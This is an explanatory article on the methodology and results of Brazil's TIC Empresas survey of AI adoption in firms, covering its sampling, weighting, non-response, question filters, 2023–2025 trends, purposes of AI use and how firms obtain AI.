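# The TIC Empresas survey and its measures of AI use in Brazilian enterprises

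## How the survey selects, interviews and weights firms

TIC Empresas (in English, ICT in Enterprises) is a survey of how Brazilian businesses use information and communication technology. The research centre Cetic.br designs and publishes it, and fees for registering .br internet addresses fund it. The survey covers firms with ten or more workers. In its 17th edition, for 2025, 17% of these firms reported using at least one type of artificial intelligence (AI). Cetic.br's book of results, *TIC Empresas 2025* (2026), converts this share into an estimated 93,475 firms. The estimate comes from 4,174 telephone interviews, so each responding firm represents, on average, roughly 130 firms in the population.

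Three linked institutions are responsible for the survey. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), created in 1995, sets strategic guidelines for the internet in Brazil and has members from government, business, the third sector and universities. NIC.br, its executive arm, registers and maintains .br domain names, according to its *Who we are*. Cetic.br has been a department of NIC.br since 2005 and a UNESCO Category 2 Center since 2012.

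Cetic.br relies on the national statistical office, the Brazilian Institute of Geography and Statistics (IBGE), for its list of firms, but is not part of IBGE. IBGE is also represented in the group of volunteer outside experts who discuss the indicators, design and analysis with Cetic.br. The 2025 group included people from the ministries of industry and of labour, the government's economic research institute Ipea, the development bank BNDES, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp, the software companies' association Abes and several universities. The polling company Ipsos-Ipec managed the interviewing.

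### Which firms the survey covers

Selection starts from IBGE's central business register, Cempre. It lists organisations that have a tax number and either answered one of IBGE's economic surveys or filed the annual employee return with the labour ministry. It excludes informal businesses.

Cempre lists establishments, but the survey covers firms. According to Cetic.br's methodology report, *Relatório Metodológico TIC Empresas 2025*, statisticians group all addresses that share the first eight digits of a tax number, add up their workers, and keep the sector and region of the first record. A supermarket chain with branches in four regions therefore appears once, under one region. The statisticians then drop firms with fewer than ten workers, non-business organisations and state-owned companies. "Workers" includes partners, family members, temporary staff and self-employed people whom the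 firm pays directly, but not consultants or the staff of outside contractors.

Finally, the survey includes only firms in manufacturing; construction; trade and vehicle repair; transport, storage and post; accommodation and food; information and communication; real estate, professional and administrative services; and arts, sport, recreation and other services. It excludes agriculture, mining, electricity and gas, water and waste, finance and insurance, public administration, education, health, domestic service and international bodies. This choice of sectors follows a United Nations manual on digital-economy statistics, which Cetic.br uses to keep its figures comparable with those of other countries.

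These exclusions matter for an AI figure because AI use differs so much between sectors. The launch slides for Cetic.br's *TIC Empresas 2025* (2026) report rates of 10% in accommodation and food and 49% in information and communication. The rate may be high among banks and low among farms, but the survey has no data on either, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for the whole economy. Cetic.br runs separate surveys of health, education and government, but their results cannot simply be added to this survey's.

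The survey leaves out microenterprises, which have one to nine workers. Among the firms it covers, AI use rises steeply with size, from 15% of small firms (10 to 49 workers) to 50% of large ones (250 or more). If the pattern continues downwards, including microenterprises would bring the overall rate below 17%. Each firm counts once, whatever its payroll or turnover, so the share of Brazilian workers whose employer uses AI could be quite different from the share of firms that use it.

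### Drawing the sample

Before selecting firms, Cetic.br sorts them into strata by region, sector and size. Five regions, eight sector groups and four size bands (10 to 19, 20 to 49, 50 to 249, and 250 or more workers) give up to 160 strata. If a stratum contains no firms, Cetic.br merges it with the preceding size band in the same region and sector. It then draws a simple random sample within each stratum, so every firm in a stratum has the same chance of selection.

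Cetic.br deliberately gives firms in different strata different chances of selection, because a sample in strict proportion to the population would contain very few large firms and few from the sparsely populated North. The planned 2025 sample of 4,492 firms included 804 large firms (18%) and 466 firms from the North. The allocation also takes account of how well each stratum responded in earlier editions. Cetic.br also draws a random reserve in each stratum, which interviewers use to replace firms they cannot interview.

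### The interviews

Interviewers survey firms by telephone, reading from a questionnaire on a computer screen. For the 2025 edition, they interviewed about a third of the sample in each of three waves, which ran from February to June 2025, June to November 2025, and September 2025 to January 2026. The published AI figure therefore averages answers collected over almost a year. Because AI is spreading quickly, firms in the last wave may well have answered differently from those in the first.

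The waves let the survey cover more topics without lengthening the call. Four modules run in all three waves: general information on computer systems, internet use, software, and new technologies. Electronic commerce runs only in waves 1 and 2, skills in waves 1 and 3, and security and privacy in waves 2 and 3, so those topics have smaller samples and wider margins of error. The AI questions, which Cetic.br adapts from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, are part of the new technologies module and therefore use the full sample.

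The preferred respondent is the head of IT or whoever does the equivalent job. The long list of acceptable posts also includes systems development managers, employees with influence over technology decisions and, last, the owner or a partner. In firms that report 250 or more workers, interviewers also look for a second person, preferably the head of accounting or finance, to answer questions on electronic commerce and online activities. Only the first respondent answers the questions on AI. That person probably knows what everyone uses in a company of twelve people, but the head of IT in a company of two thousand may not know of every tool that the marketing department has started paying for.

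An interview lasts about 25 minutes. Cetic.br's fieldwork report, *Relatório de Coleta de Dados TIC Empresas 2025*, records a team of 42 interviewers and two supervisors, and 23 test interviews to check the length, order and wording of the questions. If nobody answers, interviewers call a number up to nine times, at different hours, before giving up.

### From answers to national estimates

Firms in different strata had different chances of selection, so unweighted results would be biased. In particular, they would overstate AI use, because the sample overrepresents large firms, which use AI most. Cetic.br corrects for this by weighting the answers in three steps.

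The first is the basic weight, the inverse of the chance of selection. If a stratum holds N firms and the sample takes n of them, each selected firm gets the weight

w = N / n.

Next comes non-response. Within each stratum, statisticians multiply the basic weights of the firms that answered by a common factor, so that they add up to the whole stratum again:

w* = w × N / (sum of w over the firms that answered).

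In a hypothetical stratum of 1,000 firms, Cetic.br selects 100 and 8 answer. The basic weight is 1,000 / 100 = 10. The eight respondents' weights add up to only 8 × 10 = 80, so each is multiplied by a correction factor of 1,000 / 80 = 12.5. Each respondent's new weight is 10 × 12.5 = 125, which means it represents 125 firms. If two of the eight use AI, the estimate for the stratum is 250 firms, or 25%. If no firm in a stratum answers, statisticians merge that stratum with a neighbouring one.

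The third step is calibration. After mergers of this kind, the weights may no longer add up to the true number of firms in, say, construction or the Northeast. Cetic.br therefore adjusts them until they match the register's totals for each region, sector and size band. Calibration uses the firm size recorded in the register, not the size the respondent gives on the telephone.

### Who does not answer

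Interviewers approached 49,331 firms and completed 4,174 interviews, a response rate of 8%. By region, the rate was 5% in the North and 12% in the South. By sector, it was 6% in accommodation and food and 10% in information and communication. By size, it was 7% among firms with 10 to 19 workers and 10% among large firms. Cetic.br's *Relatório de Coleta de Dados TIC Empresas 2024* reports a similar rate of 9% for the previous edition, with 4,453 interviews from 50,807 firms approached.

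Weighting corrects well for the differences just listed. Southern firms responded at more than twice the rate of northern firms, so each northern response receives a larger correction. Information and communication firms, the heaviest users of AI, are over-represented among respondents, and the weights reduce them to their true share.

What no weight can repair is a difference in AI use between the firms that answer and otherwise similar firms, of the same region, sector and size, that do not. The correction in the second step assumes that there is none. In the invented stratum, suppose that only 10% of the 92 silent firms use AI, against 25% of the eight that answered. The true rate among the hundred is then about 11%, and the weighted estimate is still 25%. In general

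error = (1 − response rate) × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who do not).

At a response rate of 8%, the error in the estimate is 92% of any difference in AI use between the firms that answered and those that did not. If the rate of AI use were five percentage points lower among the firms that did not answer, the national figure would be 4.6 points too high.

The call records offer only hints about whether such a difference exists. In 2025, 55% of the cases ended with every call unanswered and another 17% with an invalid number. In 14%, an interviewer spoke to someone at the firm but never completed the interview. In the more detailed 2024 log, outright refusals account for only 7%. In 1,194 cases, the phone number in the register reached the firm's accountant, who would not give out the firm's own number.

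Most of the loss comes from failing to reach anyone, and an out-of-date telephone number may have little to do with whether a firm uses AI. But interviewers also close a case for good when the firm cannot say who knows its technology best, which seems more likely at firms with little technology. A manager with new systems to describe may also be more willing to spend 25 minutes on the interview. Both would push the estimate of AI use upwards. An opposite effect is conceivable, since a firm that has moved its customers to messaging apps may have stopped answering the telephone.

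A 2023 survey of firms in São Paulo state offers a rough outside check on TIC Empresas. SEADE, the state's statistics office, ran it with Cetic.br, and OECD's *Survey of artificial intelligence in the state of São Paulo, Brazil* reports the results. The team tried to contact all 4,557 medium and large firms on its list in manufacturing and two branches of computer and information services. It confirmed that 2,561 were active in the state, and 1,542 of those completed the questionnaire. They made up 60% of the active firms and 34% of the whole list; the 34% is the fairer comparison with the 8% for TIC Empresas. Only 7% used AI, whereas TIC Empresas found 24% among medium firms and 41% among large ones for the same year.

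The wide gap is consistent with firms that use AI being more willing to answer TIC Empresas. But the São Paulo survey used a different questionnaire and covered mostly manufacturers in a single state, so non-response is only one of several possible explanations. The gap is a reason for caution about the level of the Brazilian figure, although it does not measure the error.

Comparisons over time are more reliable. If the same kinds of firms fail to respond every year, the error is similar in each edition and largely cancels out when editions are compared. Response was nearly identical in 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with this pattern but does not prove it.

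### Margins of error

Even with a full response, a sample would miss the true figure by some amount because the firms are chosen at random. The margin of error is the range around an estimate that reflects this chance variation. Cetic.br calculates it as 1.96 times the standard error, taking the strata into account, and publishes it for every cell of every table. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, which means that if Cetic.br repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true value. The margin does not include the non-response error described above, which could easily be larger because 92% of the approached firms are missing.

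A simple random sample of 4,174 firms with a rate of 17% would have a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.17 × 0.83 / 4,174), or about 1.1 percentage points. The actual margin is likely to be wider because the firms' weights are very unequal. Margins are also wider for smaller groups. For the 406 information and communication firms in the planned sample, the same formula gives nearly five points at a rate of 49%.

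This is why Cetic.br allows readers to break down the results by region, sector or size, but not by combinations of them. The sample is large enough to estimate the share of firms using AI among large firms (50%) or among information and communication firms (49%). It is too small to estimate the share among large information and communication firms, or to compare manufacturers in the North with those in the South. The planned sample has 466 northern firms, an average of about 58 in each of the eight sector groups. At a rate of 17%, the margin of error for a group of that size would be about ten points either way, so the true figure could as easily be 8% as 26%. Calibration does not help, because it matches the totals for each region and each sector separately, not for their combinations.

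## How the AI adoption rate is computed and how it has changed

The 17% comes from a single question, H9. In the questionnaire for Cetic.br's *TIC Empresas 2024*, the interviewer asks "Esta empresa utiliza tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial para...?" ("Does this company use artificial intelligence technologies for...?") and reads out seven endings. The respondent answers yes or no to each. The interviewer can also record "don't know" or a refusal, but does not offer these as options. Cetic.br kept the technology module unchanged in 2025 so that the results would be comparable with 2024's.

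One yes is enough to make a firm an AI user. With the weights described above, the calculation is

adoption rate = (sum of the weights of firms with at least one yes) / (sum of the weights of all firms).

A firm that answers "don't know" seven times counts in the denominator of the adoption rate but not the numerator, so it affects the rate in the same way as a firm that answers no.

H9 is in the present tense and has no reference period, whereas the neighbouring questions on Big Data, robots and 3D printing all begin "in the last 12 months". A firm that tried an AI tool and dropped it before the interview should therefore answer no. A firm that was interviewed in February 2025 and adopted AI in June counts as a non-user for the whole edition.

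### Firms that never hear the question

Interviewers ask H9 only of firms that have an IT area or department or, failing that, an IT specialist. But Cetic.br reports the results of questions with this filter as shares of all firms, according to a note in the results tables of its *TIC Empresas 2024* (2025). A restaurant with twelve workers and no IT area or specialist therefore counts as a firm without AI, even if its owner writes the menus with a chatbot.

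There are many such firms. The Big Data question has the same filter, and in Cetic.br's 2025 results, 55% of firms in the Southeast, 57% in the Centre-West and 62% in the South answered neither yes nor no to it. The share was 18% in information and communication and 70% in accommodation and food. Interviewers presumably never asked these firms the question.

If so, the adoption rate is the share of firms asked multiplied by the share of those firms that say yes at least once. In information and communication, the survey asked 82% of firms and 49% of all firms use AI, so about 60% of those asked use it. In accommodation and food, it asked 30% and 10% of all firms use AI, or about 33% of those asked. The gap between the two sectors is fivefold among all firms but less than twofold among firms with IT staff. Much of the difference between sectors therefore comes from the share of firms that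 have IT staff.

Treating the other firms as non-users is reasonable for warehouse robots or machine learning, which a firm can hardly run without technical help. It is less reasonable for tools that anybody can open in a browser. The firms that interviewers never asked are somewhat more than half of the total, so if one in ten of them used AI, the national rate would be five or six percentage points higher. This error lowers the estimate, whereas non-response probably raises it, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

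### The seven types

The seven endings, in the order in which interviewers read them, are listed here with an invented example of each.

- **Text mining and analysis of written language.** Software sorts customers' complaints by subject.
- **Speech recognition.** A call centre turns its recorded calls into searchable text.
- **Natural language generation, written or spoken.** A shop's chatbot composes replies to customers.
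- **Image recognition and processing.** A camera on a bottling line spots damaged caps.
- **Machine learning for prediction and data analysis.** A supermarket forecasts next week's bread sales from past sales.
- **Workflow automation.** A system reads incoming invoices and sends each one to the right manager for approval.
- **Physical movement of machines through autonomous decisions.** A robot carries pallets across a warehouse and steers around people.

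The types describe functions, so they overlap. The invoice system in the example both analyses text and automates a workflow, so its owner could reasonably answer yes to both types. An enterprise that uses a general-purpose chatbot could reasonably answer yes to three or four.

Workflow automation is the most loosely defined of the seven types of AI in the survey. The questionnaire gives robots, vehicles and drones as examples of machine movement, but gives no example of automation. An accounting package that sends a reminder when a bill falls due follows a fixed rule, and most specialists would not call it AI, but a busy manager might. This matters for the adoption rate because automation is by far the most common type, reported by 68% of AI users in 2025. Without it, the rate would be between 6.5%, the share of all firms that report text mining, and 17%. The published percentages do not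 narrow that range because they do not show how many firms reported only automation.

A yes also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI or what it gains from it. A firm that uses AI cameras to inspect every bottle counts the same as one where a single salesperson occasionally uses a chatbot. The respondent has to judge whether the salesperson's use counts as use by "this company", especially if she pays for the subscription herself.

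### The rate by year, size and sector

The adoption rate was 13% in 2023 and 2024 and 17% in 2025. According to Cetic.br, this was the first rise since it began measuring AI in 2021. Comparisons with 2021 need some care because a note in the tables of *TIC Empresas 2021* restricts questions of this kind to firms with an IT area or department and does not mention specialists. The effect may have been small, since the share of firms left out was similar in 2021 and 2024 in several sectors (for instance, 19% and 16% in information and communication).

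The 2025 estimate of 93,475 firms using AI implies a population of about 550,000 firms. Even the simple margin of 1.1 percentage points amounts to about 6,000 firms in either direction, so the last digits of the 93,475 figure mean little. If the population was the same size in 2024, the four-point rise means that about 22,000 more firms used AI in 2025.

The rates below come from the launch slides by Cetic.br. The last column is a calculation that shows roughly how large a change between 2024 and 2025 has to be before chance in the draw of the sample becomes an unlikely explanation. For two independent samples it is

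margin on the change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two years and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of firms. The first row uses the completed interviews. The others use the planned 2025 sample for both years.

| Firms | 2023 (%) | 2024 (%) | 2025 (%) | Change 2024–2025 (points) | Approximate margin on the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 13 | 17 | +4 | 1.5 |
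| Small | 11 | 10 | 15 | +5 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 24 | 29 | 32 | +3 | 5.3 |
| Large | 41 | 38 | 50 | +12 | 4.8 |
| Manufacturing | 11 | 12 | 14 | +2 | 3.2 |
| Construction | 10 | 9 | 14 | +5 | 3.7 |
| Trade and vehicle repair | 12 | 10 | 17 | +7 | 3.1 |
| Transport, storage and post | 14 | 14 | 16 | +2 | 4.5 |
| Accommodation and food | 6 | 9 | 10 | +1 | 4.0 |
| Information and communication | 40 | 38 | 49 | +11 | 6.8 |
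| Real estate, professional and administrative | 18 | 20 | 24 | +4 | 5.3 |
| Arts, sport, recreation and other services | 13 | 14 | 19 | +5 | 5.5 |

The published margins are likely to be wider than these. If the unequal weights doubled the variance, every margin in the table would grow by a factor of 1.4. The rises for all firms, small firms, large firms, trade, and information and communication would still be well outside their margins, but the rise in construction would become doubtful. The changes since 2024 among medium firms and in the remaining sectors are small enough to be due to chance.

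This agrees with the executive summary of Cetic.br's *Pesquisa TIC Empresas 2025* (2026), which reports growth among small and large firms and none among medium ones. However, the rate among medium firms rose from 24% in 2023 to 29% in 2024 and 32% in 2025, and chance would not easily produce an eight-point gain over two years if the 2023 sample was of similar size. Among large firms, the rate fell from 41% to 38%, a change within the margin of error, and then rose to 50%. The increase is nine points since 2023, compared with twelve since 2024, so part of the latest rise may be a recovery from an unusually low estimate in 2024. The figures for information and communication follow the same pattern.

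Cetic.br describes the growth as significant in the Southeast and the North. The sample has so few northern firms that a change there has to be at least about five percentage points to be significant, so the northern increase was probably large.

In trade, the filter may account for part of the rise. Based on a comparison of the two years' tables, the share of trade firms that were asked the technology questions rose from about 38% in 2024 to about 45% in 2025. AI use among the firms asked rose from about 26% to 38%. If the share asked had stayed at 38%, the sector's rate would have been about 14% in 2025 instead of 17%. More trade firms now appear to have IT staff, or at least to report having them, and this alone brings more AI users into the count. In accommodation and food, the share asked fell from 37% to 30%, which held the sector's rate down even though use among the firms asked rose.

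### What changed among AI users

Cetic.br publishes the use of each of the seven types as a percentage of firms that use AI. The share of firms using AI grew from 13% in 2024 to 17% in 2025, so a type can keep the same share of AI users and still spread to many more firms. Multiplying each percentage by the adoption rate for its year gives the share of all firms that use that type. For text mining in 2024, this is 22% of 13%, or about 3%. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way from rounded figures.

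| Type of AI | 2023 (% of AI users) | 2024 (% of AI users) | 2025 (% of AI users) | 2024 (% of all firms) | 2025 (% of all firms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow automation | 66 | 63 | 68 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| Text mining | 15 | 22 | 38 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Image recognition | 32 | 33 | 31 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Language generation | 13 | 20 | 30 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Machine learning | 16 | 20 | 25 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
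| Speech recognition | 11 | 16 | 17 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Autonomous movement | 6 | 9 | 7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Percentages based on AI users have wide margins of error, because small firms dominate the weighted results and the planned sample implies only about 310 small AI users in 2024 and 470 in 2025. A change between the two years needs to reach six or seven points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The increases in text mining (16 points) and language generation (10 points) are well above that threshold. Machine learning and automation each rose five points, which is below it, and Cetic.br's executive summary likewise describes automation as stable. For machine learning, Cetic.br highlights an increase only among large firms that use AI, from 23% to 36%.

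Calling automation "stable" is fair for its share of users but misleading for its spread, because it rose from about 8% to about 12% of all firms, an increase nearly as large as that of text mining. In 2025, about 63,600 firms reported using automation, compared with 35,500 for text mining and 28,000 for language generation.

AI users also report more types of AI than before. The average number of types per user, found by adding up the seven percentages for each year, was about 1.6 in 2023, 1.8 in 2024 and 2.2 in 2025. Use therefore broadened in 2024 even though the adoption rate did not change.

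### How far generative AI explains the rise

Cetic.br links the higher rate to generative AI, such as chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or other content. The two types that grew, text mining and language generation, are both associated with these systems, which Cetic.br says would explain why more respondents report using AI. This is plausible, since in Cetic.br's household survey 32% of Brazilian internet users had used generative AI in 2025, and half of those had used it for work. The growing number of types per enterprise using AI also fits this explanation, because an enterprise can use one chatbot to summarise a contract, draft a reply and transcribe a recording, and so answer yes to three separate items.

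The questionnaire, however, has no separate item for generative AI. Firms analysed text with software long before chatbots were common, so a firm that reports text mining may be using either an older tool or a generative one. Generated pictures, video and sound fit none of the seven types, although Eurostat has since added an item for them. Language generation is the type closest to a chatbot, and 70% of firms using AI in 2025 did not report it.

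The growth of automation is harder to explain by generative AI alone. If all the additional AI users of 2025 had adopted only text mining or language generation, and existing users had changed nothing, automation would have stayed at about 8% of all firms and its share of AI users would have fallen from 63% to about 48%. Instead, the share rose to 68%. Either many of the new users also automate workflows, or many existing users took up automation in the same year. A manager who has a chatbot answering routine e-mails may well describe this as automating a workflow, which would fit the generative explanation. But in that case the list of AI types can hardly serve as evidence for the explanation, because almost any answer would be compatible with it.

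The results by sector are also mixed. In accommodation and food, the share of AI users using text mining rose from 13% to 51%, the sharpest increase in the survey, while the sector's adoption rate went from 9% to 10%. The text mining figures are based on few firms, perhaps forty a year, but the change is too large to be explained by the small sample alone. Restaurants and hotels seem to have changed how they use AI without many more of them adopting it. In information and communication, adoption rose by 11 points, but Cetic.br does not list the sector among those where text mining increased. If generative tools were bringing new firms into the count everywhere, adoption should also have clearly risen in the sectors where text mining grew most.

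The spread of customer-management software (CRM) may also have contributed, since a firm can become an AI user by renewing a licence if the supplier has built AI functions into the package. CRM use rose from 25% to 31% of firms in the same year. Cetic.br found that this growth was concentrated among small firms and in the Southeast, two of the groups in which AI use also grew. Respondents may also have become more willing to call software they already had "AI". Cetic.br's own explanation is compatible with this, since it concerns why respondents *say* that they use AI.

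On balance, the figures support generative AI as an explanation for the shift towards language tools among AI users more than for the four-point rise in adoption. The filter on H9 makes this harder to test, because interviewers never ask about AI at small firms with no IT specialist, where a chatbot is likely to be the first and only AI tool. The survey could therefore overstate generative AI's part in the measured rise while missing much of its spread. Cetic.br makes anonymised answers available to researchers, who could count the firms that answered yes only to text mining and language generation. A sharp increase in that group between 2024 and 2025 would be better evidence of generative AI's role than the published percentages are, although each edition draws a new sample and so cannot show when a particular firm began using AI.

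## What firms use AI for, how they obtain it and what holds them back

Interviewers ask firms that report at least one type of AI what they use it for and how they obtained it. For the question on use, they read out seven business areas without examples, and a firm can say yes to as many as apply. Cetic.br's *H10* (2025) and *H10* (2026), two tables named after the indicator, give the results for 2024 and 2025. The last column below is the 2025 share multiplied by the adoption rate of 17%.

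| Purpose | All AI users, 2024 (%) | All AI users, 2025 (%) | Large AI users, 2024 (%) | Large AI users, 2025 (%) | All firms, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing or sales | 37 | 44 | 28 | 42 | 7.5 |
| Organising business administration processes | 33 | 35 | 29 | 40 | 6.0 |
| Company management | 35 | 34 | 24 | 33 | 5.8 |
| Digital security | 36 | 34 | 39 | 47 | 5.8 |
| Human resources or recruitment | 28 | 24 | 27 | 35 | 4.1 |
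| Production processes | 24 | 23 | 22 | 28 | 3.9 |
| Logistics | 24 | 22 | 23 | 31 | 3.7 |

Among all AI users, only the share using it for marketing or sales rose enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, and the rise was barely large enough. The share using it for human resources fell, but that may well be due to chance. The share of all firms using AI for human resources still rose, from about 3.6% to 4.1%, because more firms used AI.

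The average number of purposes per firm using AI, calculated by adding up the seven percentages, stayed at 2.2 overall but rose from 1.9 to 2.6 in large firms. Because the average number of AI types per firm using AI rose over the same year, smaller firms seem to have added types of AI without using it in more parts of the business. An example would be a chatbot that serves only the marketing department.

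Sectors use AI for different purposes, as one would expect. Half of the AI users in transport, storage and post use it for logistics, compared with 15% to 26% in the other sectors. Among AI users in construction, half apply it to organising administrative processes, while only 14% use it in production.

### Support tasks or core business

Cetic.br concludes that firms use AI mainly in support processes and not in activities directly tied to their core business. The totals fit this conclusion, since production and logistics are the least common uses. But core activities differ between firms. In trade, where selling is core, 44% of AI users apply it to marketing or sales. Half of the AI users in transport use it for logistics, which is central to a haulier's business. In manufacturing, only 26% use it for production. The conclusion therefore fits factories better than shops or hauliers, although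 the marketing or sales figure doesn't distinguish shops that only write advertisements with AI from those that use it to set prices.

The seven options fit many service firms poorly. A law office that drafts contracts with AI is using it in its core work, but the manager may not think of drafting as a "production process". No option covers product development or customer service either, so a software company that builds AI into its product has no obvious way to report this. Some of service firms' core use of AI probably goes unrecorded or is reported under administration.

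Even among manufacturers, the reported uses of AI changed between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, 44% of the manufacturers that used AI applied it to production, more than to any other purpose, and 39% applied it to logistics. In 2025, those shares were 26% and 15%. Taken at face value, the production figures mean that the share of all manufacturers using AI in production fell from about 5% to under 4%, even though AI use in the sector was, if anything, growing.

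The planned sample implies only 100 to 120 manufacturers with AI in each year. The margin of error for a change between the two years is therefore about 12 points, or perhaps 17 if unequal weights double the variance. The drop in production is barely outside the wider margin, but the drop in logistics is well outside it. The two tables allow 112 comparisons (seven purposes in 16 groups of firms), so five or six changes should exceed their margins by chance alone. A difference in how respondents understood the options could also have contributed to the drops. Neither year's figure is a good basis for a claim about AI on the factory floor.

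The 2023 São Paulo survey, which used more detailed options, gives some reason to doubt that production use is marginal. OECD reports that customer-facing services were the most common use, at 49% of the AI users in that survey, followed by 44% for process control, automation and optimisation of production, including predictive maintenance and automated support for programmers. AI was used to detect defects and anomalies by 28%, although the last two groups may overlap. Cetic.br cites the survey as further evidence that firms use AI in auxiliary processes, but controlling a production line is hard to describe as auxiliary.

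### Buying, adapting and building

In 2025, 80% of firms that used AI had acquired ready-made software or systems, and 54% had hired outside suppliers to develop or modify them.

| How the firm obtained AI | All AI users, 2024 (%) | All AI users, 2025 (%) | Large AI users, 2024 (%) | Large AI users, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired ready-made software or systems | 76 | 80 | 77 | 81 |
| Hired outside suppliers to develop or modify them | 56 | 54 | 55 | 60 |
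| Own staff modified software or systems | 30 | 30 | 34 | 41 |
| Own staff modified open-source software | 27 | 26 | 30 | 39 |
| Own staff developed them | 25 | 26 | 24 | 37 |

Firms could give several answers, so the percentages add up to far more than 100. At least 34% of firms that use AI must have both bought a ready-made system and paid a supplier for development or modification (80 + 54 − 100).

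The clearest change is the increase in large firms developing their own AI. Their share of the large firms that use AI rose by 13 points, about twice the margin of error on the change. AI use among large firms also grew, so the share of all large firms that develop their own rose from about 9% to about 18%. Cetic.br sees this as the beginnings of a research and development ecosystem, but notes that the indicator does not measure what kind of technology the firms develop.

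Answers to a separate question on job titles suggest that much of this development is fairly basic. According to Cetic.br's launch slides, only 7% of large firms have a machine learning engineer or AI developer. Well over half of the large firms that report developing AI therefore have neither. Some of them have data scientists, as 16% of large firms do. Others may have had a programmer connect a commercial language model to the company's customer records, which counts as development but involves little research.

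In an essay in Cetic.br's 2025 book, the management researcher Natália Marroni Borges describes two other routes, which don't fit the five answers well. One is "shadow AI", employees' use of AI tools without the company's authorisation. The other is generative AI that suppliers such as Microsoft and SAP add to platforms their customers already have.

Interviewers then ask about "partnerships or actions for the development of AI". In 2025, 10% of AI users had a partnership with a university or research centre, 10% with a foundation or non-profit association and 8% with a government body. The question also covers buying systems or software from other companies. Only 48% of AI users reported doing this, although 80% had acquired ready-made systems. Some respondents presumably did not regard a purchase as developing AI, and some may have acquired their systems without paying.

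The use of "open AI systems" rose from 26% to 33%. The questionnaire does not define the term, which could mean models that anyone may download and run or chatbots that are open to the public. Part of the rise probably comes from the use of such chatbots, because the share of AI users whose staff modified open-source software did not grow.

Based on the low figure for universities, Cetic.br concludes that policy should encourage closer ties between research and business. The figure is low partly because most firms that use AI buy it from others, and a hotel that subscribes to a chatbot, for example, has little to research. But such ties are uncommon even among firms that develop their own AI. If those firms held every university partnership, fewer than four in ten of them would have one (10 out of 26).

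### Reasons for not using AI

The survey does ask firms why they do not use AI. In the 2024 questionnaire by Cetic.br, question H13 is for firms that have an IT area or specialist but did not say yes to any of the seven types. Interviewers read out nine possible reasons:

- The costs seem too high.
- The firm lacks people with the skills to use AI.
- AI is incompatible with the firm's equipment, software or systems.
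- The necessary data are unavailable or of poor quality.
- The firm worries about violating data protection and privacy.
- The legal consequences are unclear, for example if AI causes damage.
- The firm has ethical reservations.
- AI is not useful to the firm.
- The firm does not know which AI technologies would suit its activities.

Cetic.br left the technology questions unchanged in the 2025 edition, so it asked firms H13 again. But the launch slides and the analysis in the 2025 book give no percentages for any of the nine reasons, so they don't show whether cost, skills or lack of interest matters most.

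Even complete results would cover only a little over a third of the firms that don't use AI. These are the roughly three in ten of all firms that remain after excluding the 17% that use AI and those with no IT area or specialist. A shortage of skilled people is probably most common among the firms that the question doesn't cover.

Citing the OECD, Cetic.br argues that adopting new technology is difficult, even in developed countries, more because of organisational matters such as changing work processes, uncertain regulation and high costs than because firms don't understand what the technology does. The missing H13 percentages could be used to test this for Brazil, since the question's options include cost, legal uncertainty and lack of knowledge.

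### Indirect evidence on staff, data and computing

Other results show what resources firms have. They are at best indirect evidence of barriers, because a firm may lack a resource it would not need for AI, or may never have wanted AI.

Few firms have specialist posts. In 2025, 3% of all firms had a data scientist, 3% a statistician or data engineer, 2% an AI project manager and 1% a machine learning engineer or AI developer. In addition, 1% had someone responsible for AI risk, AI ethics or digital trust and safety. But firms don't need such posts to use AI. Half of large firms use it and 16% have a data scientist, so at least a third of all large firms use AI without one. A lack of specialists may limit what a firm can build, but the firm can still buy finished products.

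Data collection looks similarly modest, with 20% of firms collecting data internally from their processes and staff and 16% from customers and users. Only 8% acquired data from a partner company, and 3% to 4% from each of the other sources (commercial data providers, research institutes and government). Among large firms, internal collection rose from 44% to 56% in a year. The filter on H9 applies here too, so 20% of all firms corresponds to more than 40% of those asked. Respondents also seem to interpret "collecting data" narrowly, since practically every firm keeps records of its sales and staff.

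Among firms with internet access, 36% paid for cloud processing capacity, which means renting computing power from a provider, up from 33% in 2024 and 16% in 2017. Cetic.br treats cloud services as a prerequisite for more complex uses of AI. That is reasonable for firms that train or run their own models, but a firm that subscribes to a finished AI service needs no such contract, since the supplier does the computing. Cloud capacity is also not enough by itself, because at least half of the firms that pay for it do not use AI.

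The skills module comes closer to covering obstacles, but it concerns IT specialists in general. All firms say whether, in the last 12 months, they had no need to hire one, tried and failed, or tried and succeeded. Those that tried also say whether they had trouble with a lack of candidates, qualifications or experience, or with high salary demands. The launch slides and the book's analysis do not report these answers either. In any case, the answers would not identify a firm that never considered AI because nobody there knew enough to suggest it. Its manager would truthfully say that the firm had no need to hire.

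### Obstacles that AI users name

The São Paulo survey has published results on obstacles, but only from firms that already use AI. It is part of a larger project that also surveyed 840 AI-using firms in the G7 countries, as described in the OECD's *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Firms*. In São Paulo, SEADE used nearly the same questionnaire, which Cetic.br had helped build and test. Fábio Senne and Leonardo Lins of Cetic.br also contributed to Freire, Mingardo and colleagues' (2024) chapter on the survey, in *Survey on the use of Artificial Intelligence in manufacturing and ICT enterprises*.

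SEADE contacted every firm on its list instead of a sample because few firms used AI. It reached them by telephone or e-mail between February and July 2023. Of the 1,542 firms that responded, 1,467 were manufacturers. The OECD warns that the margins of error are wide and does not break down the AI users by sector or size.

The number of AI users is unclear. The OECD reports 167, which is 11% of the firms that responded but 7% of the 2,561 active firms. Correcting for non-response cannot explain the difference, because medium and large manufacturers, which together make up 95% of the active firms, responded at almost the same rate. The 167 may be an estimate for all active firms, in which case only about 100 users responded. Or the published rate of 7% may count firms that did not respond as non-users, in which case it should be nearer 11%. Even at 11%, most of the gap with the TIC Empresas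 rate would remain.

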